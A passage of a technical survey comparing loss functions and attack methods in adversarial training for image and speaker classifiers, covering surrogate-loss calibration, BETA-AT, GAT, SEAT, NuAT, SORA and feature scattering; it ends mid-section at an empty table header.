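In the standard counterexample, both classes are spread evenly over the same ball of radius ε. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, and no attack can raise that error. A second classifier has a score of 0.01 everywhere except at the centre, where its score is −0.01. Every point is within ε of the centre, so an attacker can always get either answer and the robust error is 100%. Yet the worst-case cross-entropy is 0.698, close to the minimum of 0.693, and it approaches that minimum as the scores shrink.

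Some losses avoid this problem. Meunier and colleagues show that a shifted sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(a − τ)) with τ above zero, is calibrated. With τ = 1 and an input whose two labels are equally likely, its average is 0.73 for a score of 0 and 0.61 for scores of 2 or −2, so the average loss is lower when the classifier gives a clear answer. However, such a loss isn't convex, which makes it harder to minimize. Bao and colleagues compared the best linear classifiers under a calibrated loss and a convex one on a small artificial dataset. With the calibrated loss, 1.2% of the points were close enough to the boundary for an attack to succeed, compared with 10.4% with the convex loss.

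Bao and colleagues originally stated that calibration implies consistency, but withdrew the claim after Awasthi and colleagues found a counterexample. Awasthi and colleagues then argued that no continuous loss is consistent without assumptions about the data. Meunier and colleagues object that this result relies on counting a score of exactly 0 as wrong for both labels, a convention under which convex losses fail even without an attacker. Frank and Niles-Weed later assigned a score of 0 to one of the classes and allowed classifiers of any form. Under those conditions, a loss is consistent exactly when some score has a lower expected loss than a score of 0 at an input where both labels are equally likely. The shifted sigmoid meets this condition, but no convex loss does.

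Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, explains why these failures rarely matter. The counterexample depends on an unusual dataset in which the two classes are identical. If a classifier with zero robust error exists, the robust error of any classifier is at most 1.44 times its worst-case cross-entropy, so a low worst-case cross-entropy guarantees a low robust error. Label noise weakens this guarantee but doesn't remove it. In one of Frank's examples, two groups of points are too far apart for an attack to confuse, but a quarter of the labels in each group are wrong. The bound implies that if the cross-entropy is within 0.001 of its minimum, the robust error is within about 2 percentage points of its minimum.

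For two overlapping bell curves of equal width, convex losses remain consistent as long as the attacker's budget is less than half the distance between the centres. With a larger budget, the attacker could move the two centres past each other.

Frank also studies a game in which the attacker must shift the data first and the defender then fits the best possible classifier to the shifted data. In this game, any shift that is worst for cross-entropy is provably also worst for classification error. So with two classes, the cross-entropy attack is the right one whether the classifier is fixed or can respond.

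The non-zero-sum argument therefore needs at least three classes, because with two, an exact version of BETA training is the same as ordinary adversarial training with cross-entropy. The theory also weakens the other half of the argument, Robey and colleagues' claim that the defender can safely minimize an upper bound such as cross-entropy once the attack is right. In the ball example the attack is exact, and minimizing cross-entropy can still lead to a robust error of 100%. The upper bound holds there, but it is about 1 in base-2 logarithms, which is consistent with every answer being wrong.

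## Which inner loss trains the most robust models in controlled comparisons?

A loss that makes a good test attack can still be a poor choice for training, because the model changes in response to a training attack. In *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020) compared losses on a CIFAR-10 model already trained with TRADES. Under 100 steps of PGD, the model kept 55.61% accuracy when the attack maximized cross-entropy and 54.19% when it maximized the margin loss, so the margin loss was the better test of this model. To find the better loss for training, researchers have to train a separate model against each loss, keep everything else the same, and test all the models with the same strong attacks.

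### Six combinations of inner and outer loss

In 2020, Gowal and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models with combinations of three inner losses (cross-entropy, KL divergence and the margin loss) and two outer losses (the TRADES loss and the "standard" one, cross-entropy on the attacked image). Every model was a WRN-28-10, a network with 28 layers, ten times the usual width and 36 million weights. Every training attack took ten PGD steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.

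They trained two models for each combination, kept each model's best checkpoint on 1,024 held-out images, and tested the better of the two models in two ways. The weak test was 40 steps of PGD on the margin loss. The strong test counted an image as robust only if it survived all three attacks. Two were self-adjusting versions of PGD with five restarts, one using cross-entropy and the other a rescaled margin loss. The third was MultiTargeted, which aims at one wrong class at a time, with 200 steps and ten restarts.

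With only the CIFAR-10 training images, the results were:

| Outer loss | Inner objective | Clean | Weak test | Strong test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Cross-entropy | 84.85% | 53.87% | 50.80% | 3.07 |
| Standard | KL divergence | 88.21% | 50.67% | 48.53% | 2.14 |
| Standard | Margin | 85.12% | 54.72% | 48.79% | 5.93 |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy | 83.01% | 54.19% | 52.76% | 1.43 |
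| TRADES | KL divergence | 82.74% | 53.85% | 51.91% | 1.94 |
| TRADES | Margin | 81.60% | 54.47% | 51.28% | 3.19 |

They repeated the experiment with 500,000 extra pseudo-labelled images:

| Outer loss | Inner objective | Clean | Weak test | Strong test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Cross-entropy | 90.93% | 61.46% | 58.41% | 3.05 |
| Standard | KL divergence | 91.86% | 59.49% | 56.89% | 2.60 |
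| Standard | Margin | 90.01% | 61.53% | 55.18% | 6.35 |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy | 89.12% | 61.25% | 58.98% | 2.27 |
| TRADES | KL divergence | 88.36% | 61.11% | 59.45% | 1.66 |
| TRADES | Margin | 86.88% | 61.37% | 57.82% | 3.55 |

Under the weak test, standard training with the margin loss has the highest score in both tables. Under the strong test, its score drops by about 6 points, and it ranks second to last in the first table and last in the second. The weak test overstates this model's robustness because it is nearly the same attack the model trained against, with more steps. Gowal and colleagues conclude that training against the margin loss causes noticeable gradient masking. The TRADES outer loss reduces the masking but doesn't remove it. All three attacks in the strong test also use gradients, so the true robustness of the margin-trained models could be even lower.

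Masking is unlikely to explain the low robustness of models trained with the KL attack and the standard outer loss, because their accuracy drops little between the tests. Their clean accuracy is the highest in both tables, which suggests that their training examples were too easy. A KL attack can succeed by making the model more confident in the right answer, and the model learns little from such an example under cross-entropy training. The same attack works much better with TRADES because TRADES penalizes a change in confidence in either direction.

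### Are the differences larger than chance?

Gowal and colleagues trained the standard cross-entropy model ten times and found a spread of 0.23 points in its robust accuracy, or 0.25 with extra data. If the other combinations vary as much, the difference between two models has a spread of about 0.33 points, or 0.35 with extra data. These are rough estimates because they measured the spread for only this combination.

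By this measure, cross-entropy is clearly the best inner objective for standard training. It leads by at least 2 points without extra data and 1.5 points with it. The 0.26-point difference between KL and margin in the first table could easily be due to chance.

For TRADES, cross-entropy leads KL by 0.85 points without extra data, which is probably a real difference. With extra data, KL leads by 0.47 points, so the best inner loss appears to depend on the amount of data, though this lead is small enough that the reversal may be noise. The margin loss is worst in both settings, 1.5 to 1.6 points behind the best loss.

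The outer loss mattered about as much as the inner one. Switching from standard training to TRADES with the same inner objective raised robust accuracy by 2.0 to 3.4 points without extra data and by 0.6 to 2.6 points with it.

Other changes in the same study had effects of similar size or larger. Increasing the perturbation budget used in training by a fifth, to 9.6/255, raised the standard model's robust accuracy from 50.80% to 51.81%. Testing a running average of the weights instead of the final weights added 1.41 points, and the extra images added 7.6 points.

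For their final models, Gowal and colleagues kept the usual KL attack of TRADES and combined it with weight averaging, a different activation function and a network of 267 million weights. These models reached 57.20% under AutoAttack without extra data and 65.88% with it, both records at the time. Small TRADES models with the same inner objective had scored 51.91% and 59.45% in the strong test, so most of the progress came from changes other than the inner objective. Data has continued to matter, and the model that held the CIFAR-10 record in April 2026 was trained on 300 million synthetic images.

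### How could training against the margin loss cause masking?

The scores don't reveal the cause, but one plausible explanation is the weakness that MultiTargeted was designed to avoid: the ordinary margin attack follows the highest wrong class, even when only a different one is within reach. An example shows why cross-entropy can be less vulnerable to this. Suppose the attack can change a single number u, which starts at 0 and can go up or down by 1. The true class has a constant logit of 2. One wrong class, the decoy, has the logit 1.5 + 0.4u and can never overtake the true class. Another, the dangerous class, has the logit 1.4 − 0.8u:

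| | u = −1 | u = 0 | u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True class | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Decoy | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Dangerous class | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Answer | Wrong | Right | Right |

At the start, the decoy is the highest wrong class, so the margin attack increases u and fails. Cross-entropy depends on all the wrong classes. The dangerous class has slightly less probability than the decoy, but its logit changes twice as fast, so the cross-entropy attack decreases u and succeeds. With small steps and a random start, the margin attack succeeds from about 46% of starting points and the cross-entropy attack from about 75%.

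When an attack fails in this way during training, the training loss is low even though an adversarial example exists. Training against the margin loss could therefore favour models with many such decoys. Selecting checkpoints with a weak attack could make this worse, because a masked checkpoint can look the most robust. Gowal and colleagues recommend using a strong attack to select checkpoints.

Masking also occurs without margin attacks. In the same study, a large network trained with MART, which treats misclassified images differently in its outer loss, scored 71.08% under 20-step PGD but 60.63% under the stronger attacks.

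### Training against BETA

BETA attacks each wrong class separately, so in the example above one of its runs would target the dangerous class and succeed from any starting point. BETA might therefore keep the advantages of the margin loss without the masking.

Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 in this way and call the method BETA-AT. They compared it with methods that use ten attack steps, testing each model at its best checkpoint on held-out data and again at the end of training. APGD is the self-adjusting version of PGD used in AutoAttack. Each cell gives the best checkpoint and then the last:

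| Training | Clean | PGD, 40 steps | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.71% / 83.21% | 45.91% / 39.45% | 44.36% / 42.62% |
| TRADES | 81.64% / 81.42% | 47.76% / 42.92% | 43.34% / 41.33% |
| MART | 78.80% / 77.20% | 48.41% / 41.55% | 45.00% / 42.90% |
| BETA-AT, 5 steps | 87.02% / 86.67% | 43.94% / 42.56% | 41.44% / 41.02% |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 85.37% / 85.30% | 45.22% / 45.00% | 44.32% / 44.12% |
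| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 82.11% / 81.72% | 49.20% / 48.70% | 45.27% / 45.25% |

Robey and colleagues claim that BETA-AT eliminates robust overfitting, the decline in test robustness late in training. It nearly did so in these runs. Between the best and last checkpoints, accuracy under 40-step PGD fell by 6.5 points for the model trained with PGD and by 0.2 points for the model trained with ten-step BETA-AT.

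The advantage mostly disappears if the other methods also keep their best checkpoint, as Gowal and colleagues did. Under APGD, ten-step BETA-AT then scores 44.32% and PGD training scores 44.36%, although BETA-AT's clean accuracy is 1.7 points higher. Twenty-step BETA-AT is 0.9 points more robust than PGD training, but its clean accuracy is 1.6 points lower.

BETA-AT also requires much more computation. The twenty-step version uses 180 gradient computations per image, compared with ten for PGD training. Even the five-step version uses 45, and it was about 3 points less robust than PGD training. Robey and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between speed and performance.

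They attribute robust overfitting to the use of cross-entropy in the attack. But BETA-AT also searches in nine directions and uses more computation, either of which might explain the improvement. Training a model against the ordinary margin loss, without early stopping, would help separate these explanations. The scores for Gowal and colleagues' margin models come only from the best checkpoints, so they can't settle the question.

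It is also unclear whether BETA-AT avoids gradient masking. One could test this directly by training one model against the ordinary margin attack and another against BETA, then running all of AutoAttack on both, including the gradient-free Square Attack. Robey and colleagues tested their trained models only with gradient attacks, and APGD was not always the strongest of them. The last checkpoint from PGD training had 42.62% accuracy under APGD but only 39.45% under ordinary PGD. An APGD score therefore can't replace a full AutoAttack result for BETA-AT.

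Their figures show no obvious masking in the ten-step model, whose best checkpoint loses only 0.9 points between 40-step PGD and APGD. The twenty-step model loses 3.9 points, which is still less than the 4.4 that TRADES loses. These networks were smaller than the one Gowal and colleagues used, and a larger network might also learn masking that defeats nine separate attacks.

### Guided attacks in one-step training

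A one-step attack can't correct its direction after it starts, so the loss that sets the direction should matter more than in multi-step training. Sriramanan and colleagues based their work on this idea. Their test attack, GAMA, maximizes

$$\max_{j\neq y}p_j(x')-p_y(x')+\lambda\,\|p(x')-p(x)\|_2^2$$

where p(x) and p(x′) are the model's probabilities for the clean and altered images. The first part is a margin between probabilities instead of logits. The last part is the squared distance between the two predictions. Its gradient gives more weight to classes whose probability has already changed a lot, which keeps the attack moving towards a class it has begun to approach. GAMA reduces λ to zero during the run, so that it ends by maximizing the margin alone. On the TRADES model from the start of this section, it lowered accuracy to 53.29%, compared with 54.19% for the plain margin attack.

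For one-step training, Sriramanan and colleagues replaced the margin with cross-entropy because they wanted the attack and the weight update to use the same loss, and they considered cross-entropy better for training. Their method, Guided Adversarial Training (GAT), adds random noise to the image, then takes one full-size step to increase cross-entropy plus the squared distance between the clean and attacked predictions. In every other batch, the attack omits the distance term to make the examples more varied. Training updates the weights to minimize cross-entropy on the clean image plus the same squared distance.

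They also tested a ten-step version, TR-GAT, which keeps the margin. It alternates between the usual KL attack of TRADES and a version of GAMA. The results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 were:

| Training | Attack steps | Clean | PGD, 500 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | One | 82.83% | 46.03% | 43.12% |
| GAT | One | 80.49% | 53.08% | 47.30% |
| PGD | Several | 82.67% | 46.96% | 44.57% |
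| TRADES | Ten | 81.73% | 52.16% | 48.75% |
| TR-GAT | Ten | 81.32% | 53.22% | 49.62% |

The one-step method gained 4.2 points over FGSM with a random start, and 7.1 points on a wider 34-layer network. The ten-step method gained only 0.9 points over TRADES, and 0.1 on the wider network. Sriramanan and colleagues say this is because weak attacks limit one-step training, while the amount of data limits multi-step training.

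We can't tell from the one-step comparison how much the attack contributed, because GAT also changes the outer loss. The ten-step comparison is better evidence about margin attacks, and the gains there are small. GAT is another case where a weak test is misleading. Under 500-step PGD it looks slightly more robust than TRADES, but under AutoAttack it is 1.5 points less robust.

### A margin attack with a linearity penalty

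Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, did use the margin loss in a one-step training attack. Their method, SEAT, also measures how far the loss departs from a straight line:

$$\big|\,\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta^\top\nabla_x\ell(x)\,\big|$$

A one-step attack treats the loss as if it rose in a straight line, and this expression measures the error in that approximation. The attack searches for an input that increases both the margin and this error. The weight update reduces the error along with cross-entropy, which should keep future one-step attacks effective. The full method also uses "flooding", which stops the cross-entropy loss from falling below a small positive value.

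Li and Yu removed one part at a time to measure its contribution on CIFAR-10:

| Version | PGD | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 54.08% | 45.8% | 8.3 |
| Without the proposed attack | 50.20% | 44.3% | 5.9 |
| Without the linearity penalty | 46.06% | 42.2% | 3.9 |
| Without flooding | 50.66% | 44.3% | 6.4 |

The proposed attack adds 3.9 points under PGD but only 1.5 under AutoAttack, so much of its apparent benefit comes from adversarial examples that PGD misses. The attack also combines the margin loss with the linearity term, so even the 1.5 points may not come from the margin. Li and Yu compare the margin directly with cross-entropy only in plots of the loss around randomly chosen images. The surface looks slightly flatter with the margin, but the plots don't measure robustness.

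As a complete method, SEAT takes little compute for its robustness. It scored 45.8% under AutoAttack after 30 epochs of about a minute and a half each. In the same comparison, PGD training scored 43.4% and TRADES 46.4%, both after 100 epochs that took several times as long.

The comparison also shows how much results can depend on the training set-up. Li and Yu's GAT model scored 39.0% under AutoAttack, while Sriramanan and colleagues had reported 47.30% for theirs. The networks were similar but not identical, and Li and Yu trained for 60 epochs instead of 100. The 8-point gap between the two GAT models is much larger than the effect of any inner loss in Gowal and colleagues' experiment.

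### Nuclear-norm training

In 2021, Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, in *Towards Efficient and Effective Adversarial Training*, argued that GAT's penalty was too strict, because it limits changes in every class score equally. Their new method, nuclear-norm adversarial training (NuAT), looks at a whole batch of images together. It places the changes in their logits in a matrix, with one row per image and one column per class. The attack then maximizes

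$$L_{\text{xent}}(X+\Delta,Y)+\lambda\,\|f(X+\Delta)-f(X)\|_*$$

where X contains the images, Δ the perturbations, Y the labels and f the logits. The nuclear norm, written ‖·‖∗, is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts in different independent directions.

The nuclear norm rewards an attack for moving the images in a batch towards different classes. For example, an attack might raise one logit by 1 for each of two images. If it raises the same class for both, the matrix of logit changes has singular values √2 and 0, and their sum, the nuclear norm, is 1.41. If it raises a different class for each, the singular values are 1 and 1, and the nuclear norm is 2. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is 1.41 in both cases, so it doesn't reward this variety.

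Sriramanan and colleagues compared the nuclear and Frobenius norms by attacking an ordinary ResNet-18. The network classified about 5% of the images correctly under the nuclear-norm attack and 21% under the Frobenius attack. The nuclear-norm attack also spread the wrong answers more evenly over the classes. This shows that the nuclear norm makes a stronger attack on an undefended model, but the comparison doesn't measure how well the attack works in training.

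NuAT alternates between this attack and one that maximizes plain cross-entropy from a random start. It trains the weights to minimize cross-entropy on the clean images plus the nuclear norm of the logit changes. Because NuAT uses the norm in both losses, its overall robustness doesn't show which use was more important. Sriramanan and colleagues also introduced versions with two attack steps and averaged weights, and report that these versions beat PGD training and TRADES with much less computation. Those additions make it even harder to isolate the effect of the attack's loss.

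*Make Some Noise* (2022) added the GAT and NuAT penalties to a different one-step attack, N-FGSM, which adds more random noise than usual before the FGSM step and doesn't clip the result back to the budget. Training with either penalty avoided catastrophic overfitting and usually improved performance. N-FGSM alone could match or beat GradAlign, which keeps nearby gradients aligned, while training three times as fast. But one-step methods still fell behind ten-step PGD as the budget grew.

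### Changing the step instead of the loss

More recent work has improved one-step training without replacing cross-entropy. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) argue in *SORA* that a model can overfit to the training attack's step size. They tested a collapsed network, trained with a budget of 8/255, against FGSM at many step sizes. Its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255.

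SORA adjusts the step to the shape of the loss:

$$\alpha^*=\min\!\Big(\alpha_{\max},\ \frac{\alpha_0}{1-r}\Big),\qquad r=\frac{p^\top g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

Here g is the gradient before the attack's step, p contains the signs of g's entries, and g′ is the gradient after the step. The ratio r is the slope of the loss in the attack's direction after the step, divided by the slope before it. If the loss is a straight line in that direction, r is 1 and SORA uses the largest allowed step, 16/255. The step is about 10/255 if the slope has halved (r = 0.5) and about 5/255 if it has fallen to zero. SORA then moves each pixel value by a random amount up to this limit.

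The weight update already computes most of what g′ requires, so the adjustment adds almost no computation. SORA uses a running average of r from earlier batches because it has to choose the step before the new gradient is available.

On CIFAR-10, SORA used the largest step for most of training, so the adjustment made little difference. It mattered much more on PathMNIST, a collection of small medical images with fine textures, where SORA scored 35.54% under AutoAttack and N-FGSM scored 1.90%. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, SORA scored 18.56% and N-FGSM 15.52%. Teymourian and colleagues used the same settings for SORA on every dataset and one published configuration for each competing method. They searched for better settings for the competitors, but found none that worked well on PathMNIST without hurting results on other datasets. NuAT's usual penalty weight made training collapse on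 datasets with more classes.

They then removed parts of SORA on PathMNIST while keeping cross-entropy as the attack's loss. Without the adaptive step size, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45.56% to 17.23%. That drop is far larger than any difference between inner losses in Gowal and colleagues' comparison, although the datasets and tests differ. In one-step training, a poor step size can evidently make an attack ineffective even if its loss works well elsewhere.

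## How does feature scattering craft training examples?

Feature scattering is a label-free attack that alters a whole batch of images at once to move the network's outputs for the altered batch as far as possible from its outputs for the original one. Zhang and Wang introduced it in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (2019), a year after they published Bilateral Adversarial Training.

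### The case against label-guided attacks

Zhang and Wang wanted to avoid label leaking and thought the existing remedies were inadequate. Adding attack steps slows training proportionally, and they argue that targeting wrong classes doesn't fully remove the leaking.

Zhang and Wang also objected to where label-guided attacks put the training examples. Natural images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, which researchers often picture as a thin, curved surface. Training on clean images fixes the decision boundary where it crosses this surface but constrains it much less elsewhere. A label-guided attack pushes each image towards this boundary. The regions where a model fails are large and overlap for many images, so the altered images crowd together there. Zhang and Wang argue that the model then learns a lot about its current boundary but trains on a distorted version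 of the data.

Ordinary attacks also perturb each image separately and ignore how it relates to others. Zhang and Wang wanted to disturb these relationships, which they expected to produce more varied examples. Variety should help because robust training needs more data than ordinary training.

These arguments motivate the method but don't prove that it works. The paper illustrates the crowding only with a plot of example data. Feature scattering takes a single step, so the concern about label leaking applies to it.

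### The distance between two batches

The method compares two batches using optimal transport, the problem of moving goods from one arrangement to another at the lowest total cost. Suppose two bakeries each have 50 loaves, two shops each need 50, and the price of delivering a loaf differs by route. A transport plan is a choice of how many loaves to send from each bakery to each shop, and the optimal plan is the cheapest one that delivers every loaf and gives each shop the 50 it needs.

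In feature scattering, the clean images are the bakeries and the altered images are the shops. With n images in each batch, every clean image sends out a share of 1/n and every altered image receives 1/n. The distance between the batches is the cost of the cheapest plan:

$$\mathcal D=\min_T\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}T_{ij}\,C_{ij},\qquad C_{ij}=1-\frac{f(x_i)\cdot f(x'_j)}{\|f(x_i)\|\,\|f(x'_j)\|}$$

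Here T_ij is the amount moved from clean image i to altered image j, and C_ij is the distance it moves, measured as the cosine distance between the two images' features. This distance is 0 if the feature vectors point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Zhang and Wang use the logits as features, which are the network's scores before it converts them to probabilities.

The cat photograph from the start has logits 2, 1 and 0 before the attack and 1, 1.5 and 0 after it, so the cosine distance between the two sets is 0.13. If an attack only doubled the original logits, the probability of "cat" would rise from 0.67 to 0.87, but the cosine distance would be 0. An attack therefore can't increase this distance just by scaling up the logits, although it can increase the KL divergence that way.

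KL divergence works for comparing two predictions, as in virtual adversarial training. But two sets of feature vectors rarely share any points, so the KL divergence between them gives no useful gradient, while the transport distance still changes smoothly as the points move.

### A batch of two

Suppose a batch has two images, with these costs:

| | Altered image 1 | Altered image 2 |
|---|---|---|
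| Clean image 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Clean image 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Matching each image to its own altered version gives pairwise distances of 0.3 and 0.4, with a mean of 0.35. Matching each image to the other's altered version gives 0.1 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.15. Any plan that splits the shares between these two matchings has a mean in between, so the distance between the two sets is the smallest mean, 0.15.

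To raise this distance, the attack has to increase the two costs in the lower-cost matching by moving altered image 2 away from clean image 1 and altered image 1 away from clean image 2. If those costs rise to 0.2 and 0.3, the distance rises to 0.25. Raising only the cost between clean image 1 and its own altered version, from 0.3 to 0.9, would leave the distance at 0.15. Once the cost of the swapped matching exceeds 0.35, matching each clean image to its own altered version has the lower cost, so the attack has to increase the costs in that matching too.

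This can send an image in an unhelpful direction. Suppose image 1 is a cat and image 2 is a dog. The altered cat is closer to the clean dog (0.2) than to its own original (0.3), which may mean that the model already misclassifies it. Pushing the altered cat away from the dog could then restore the right answer. An attack that exactly swapped the cat's and dog's features would fool the model on both images, but the transport distance would be 0.

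### Solving the matching problem quickly

Finding the exact cheapest plan requires a linear program. Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, notes that the cost of solving it becomes prohibitive beyond a few hundred points, and training would need a new solution for every batch. Cuturi's remedy is to add an entropy term, which favours plans that spread the shares over many routes. The best plan then has the form

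$$T_{ij}=a_i\,e^{-C_{ij}/\sigma}\,b_j$$

where σ is the weight of the entropy term, and a_i and b_j are scaling factors for the rows and columns. *A Review on Modern Computational Optimal Transport Methods* (2020) describes the Sinkhorn algorithm, which finds these factors by rescaling the rows and columns in turn until both have the right sums. Cuturi found it several orders of magnitude faster than exact solvers.

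With σ = 0.1, the batch of two starts from the values 0.050 and 0.368 in the first row and 0.135 and 0.018 in the second. Rescaling each row to add up to the required 0.5 gives 0.06 and 0.44 in the first row and 0.44 and 0.06 in the second. The columns now also add up to 0.5, so the algorithm can stop. This plan matches 12% of each image's share to its own altered version and has a transport cost of 0.17, slightly above the minimum of 0.15. Zhang and Wang used a much smaller σ of 0.01, which in this example gives almost exactly the optimal matching.

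### From the attack to the weight update

Each round of training has five steps:

1. Draw a batch of images and start each altered version at a random point within the perturbation budget.
2. Compute the logits for both batches and the cosine distance for every pair.
3. Find the cheapest plan with the Sinkhorn algorithm.
4. Move every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that increases the transport distance, then project the result back into the budget.
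5. Update the model's weights to reduce cross-entropy on the altered images, using their true labels.

As with KL divergence, the attack needs a random start because the gradient is zero when the two batches are identical. After the random start, the gradient for altered image j is

$$\nabla_{x'_j}\mathcal D=\sum_{i=1}^{n}T_{ij}\,\nabla_{x'_j}C_{ij}$$

so the attack pushes each altered image away from the clean images that the plan matches to it. This formula treats the plan as fixed, which is how one of the reviewers whose comments NeurIPS (2019) published with the paper understood the algorithm. Fixing the plan doesn't change the gradient if the plan is the unique cheapest one, by the same reasoning as in Danskin's theorem.

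Zhang and Wang trained with a budget of 8/255 and label smoothing of 0.5. With ten classes, this gives the true class a weight of 0.5 in the training label and each wrong class about 0.056. Cross-entropy is then lowest when the true class's logit is ln 9 ≈ 2.2 above each of the others. Without smoothing, a larger lead always lowers the loss. One reviewer had never seen such strong smoothing in adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Another noted that results in the paper's supplement were even better with smoothing of 0.8.

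### Why this is not a min-max problem

In feature scattering, the attack raises the transport distance, while the weight update lowers cross-entropy:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(\theta,x'_i,y_i)\quad\text{where}\quad(x'_1,\dots,x'_n)\in\arg\max\,\mathcal D$$

This is a bilevel optimization problem, in which the solution of an inner problem supplies the inputs to an outer one. The two problems can have different objectives. A min-max problem is the special case in which they share the same objective. Zhang and Wang point out that replacing the transport distance with the classification loss would turn their method into ordinary adversarial training.

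Feature scattering maximizes a transport distance instead of the training loss, so it loses the guarantee that a min-max problem offers when the attack finds the true maximum. Even if the attack maximizes the distance exactly, a low training loss doesn't rule out a harmful perturbation, because another perturbation might move the logits less but change the answer.

Zhang and Wang consider the separation an advantage. They describe the method as minimizing the ordinary loss on clean images plus a penalty that depends on the whole batch. Changing one image can alter the matching, and therefore the perturbations of the other images, so the penalty can't be split into a separate term for each image.

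### The original results

On CIFAR-10, Zhang and Wang compared their method with three others on a WRN-28-10. The last column uses 100 steps of PGD on a margin-type loss, a test that the paper calls CW-100:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Margin, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 36.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 85.7% | 54.9% | 44.9% | 44.8% | 45.4% |
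| Bilateral | 91.2% | 70.7% | 57.5% | 55.2% | 53.8% |
| Feature scattering | 90.0% | 78.4% | 70.5% | 68.6% | 60.6% |

Under 20-step PGD, feature scattering was 25.6 points more accurate than PGD training, although its own training attack took one step instead of seven. But switching the 100-step attack from cross-entropy to the margin loss lowered its accuracy by 8 points, while the PGD-trained model's accuracy rose slightly. A reviewer called this gap suspicious. The comparison also omits the strongest bilateral model, trained with a budget of 4/255. In the earlier paper, that model scored 60.7% under a 100-step margin attack, a result that feature scattering did not improve on.

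The results on other datasets also depended heavily on the attack. On the house-number dataset SVHN, feature scattering's accuracy was 62.9% under 20-step PGD but 52.0% under 100 steps, where it led the bilateral model by less than 2 points. On CIFAR-100, feature scattering led PGD training by 24.6 points under 20-step PGD and by 7.6 points under the 100-step margin attack.

Zhang and Wang also tested examples computed on other models. The CIFAR-10 model classified 89.0% of 20-step PGD examples from an undefended network correctly, and 81.6% of those from a second network trained with feature scattering. In *Feature Scattering Adversarial Training* (2019), their project page, they cite these figures as evidence against gradient masking. (The submitted paper had listed much lower figures, because Zhang and Wang had entered results from direct attacks by mistake. The reviewers noticed that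 attacks from other models appeared to work better than direct ones.)

### Which part of the method produced the gain?

Feature scattering combines an attack that doesn't use labels with a matching between images. Zhang and Wang tested variants that help to separate the two. In uniform matching, every clean image sends an equal share to every altered image:

| Training attack | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Margin, 100 steps |
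|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 95.3% | 29.9% | 26.2% |
| Attack using the true label | 86.9% | 56.0% | 50.3% |
| Cosine distance, each image matched to itself | 87.4% | 57.5% | 50.6% |
| Cosine distance, uniform matching | 90.0% | 57.1% | 51.4% |
| Cosine distance, optimal transport | 90.0% | 70.5% | 60.6% |

One variant matches each image to itself, which removes the label but still treats each image separately. It was only 1.5 points better than the label-guided attack under PGD, and 0.3 points better under the margin attack. So almost all of the reported gain came from optimal transport, and very little from avoiding the label and label leaking.

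Uniform matching, which also links the images in a batch, helped very little. It effectively pushes every altered image away from the same average direction. The choice of solver had a moderate effect. Replacing Sinkhorn with another approximate method, IPOT, lowered accuracy under the margin attack from 60.6% to 56.9%.

It isn't obvious why optimal transport should help so much. The distance doesn't increase when an attack succeeds by merely swapping images' features, so maximizing it seems a less direct way to find errors than the label-guided attack. Zhang and Wang credit the relationships between images. Alternatively, this training may produce a model on which the usual test attacks work badly. Zhang released the code and a trained CIFAR-10 model, and Ma, Huang and colleagues later found adversarial examples on that model that the usual attacks had missed (*Imbalanced Gradients*, 2020).

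### Adversarial Interpolation Training

Adversarial Interpolation Training (Zhang and Xu, 2020) also works on features but uses pairs of images. For each training image, it picks another at random and takes one gradient step to make the first image's features more like the second's. If the first image is a cat and the second a dog, the attack moves the cat's features toward those of that particular dog.

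The method then changes the label in the opposite direction. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, give the rule as

$$\tilde y_i=(1-\epsilon_y)\,y_i+\epsilon_y\,\frac{1-y_j}{K-1}$$

where y_i and y_j are the labels of the two images, written as vectors with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, and K is the number of classes. The second term spreads its weight evenly over every class except that of the second image. With ε_y = 0.5 and ten classes, the altered cat's label becomes 0.556 for "cat", 0 for "dog" and 0.056 for each of the other eight classes. The model therefore learns to give "dog" no probability just when the features have moved towards a dog.

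This is another bilevel problem. Jiang and colleagues call the weight update the leader and the attack the follower, and the follower maximizes the similarity between the two images' features. Their more detailed formula and pseudocode show a minimum instead, which would push the features apart. Unlike feature scattering, the method moves each altered image's features towards those of a particular partner image, so it resembles a targeted attack. But the partner is chosen at random, and in about one case in ten on CIFAR-10 it belongs to the same class, so moving towards it may cause no error.

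Jiang and colleagues retrained the method on CIFAR-10 with a 34-layer network and reported the worst of five runs. Its accuracy was 90.43% on clean images, 75.33% under 20-step PGD, 67.84% under 100-step PGD, and 61.69% under a 100-step margin-type attack. As with feature scattering, the measured robustness depended strongly on the attack used.

### Speaker recognition and other uses

Pal, Jati and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Defense for Deep Speaker Recognition Using Hybrid Adversarial Training*, applied feature scattering to recordings of 251 people reading aloud. The network had to identify the speaker, and the attacks altered the sound wave directly. The three training attacks in this table each took ten steps:

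| Training attack | Clean | PGD, 40 steps | Margin, 40 steps | Feature scattering, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
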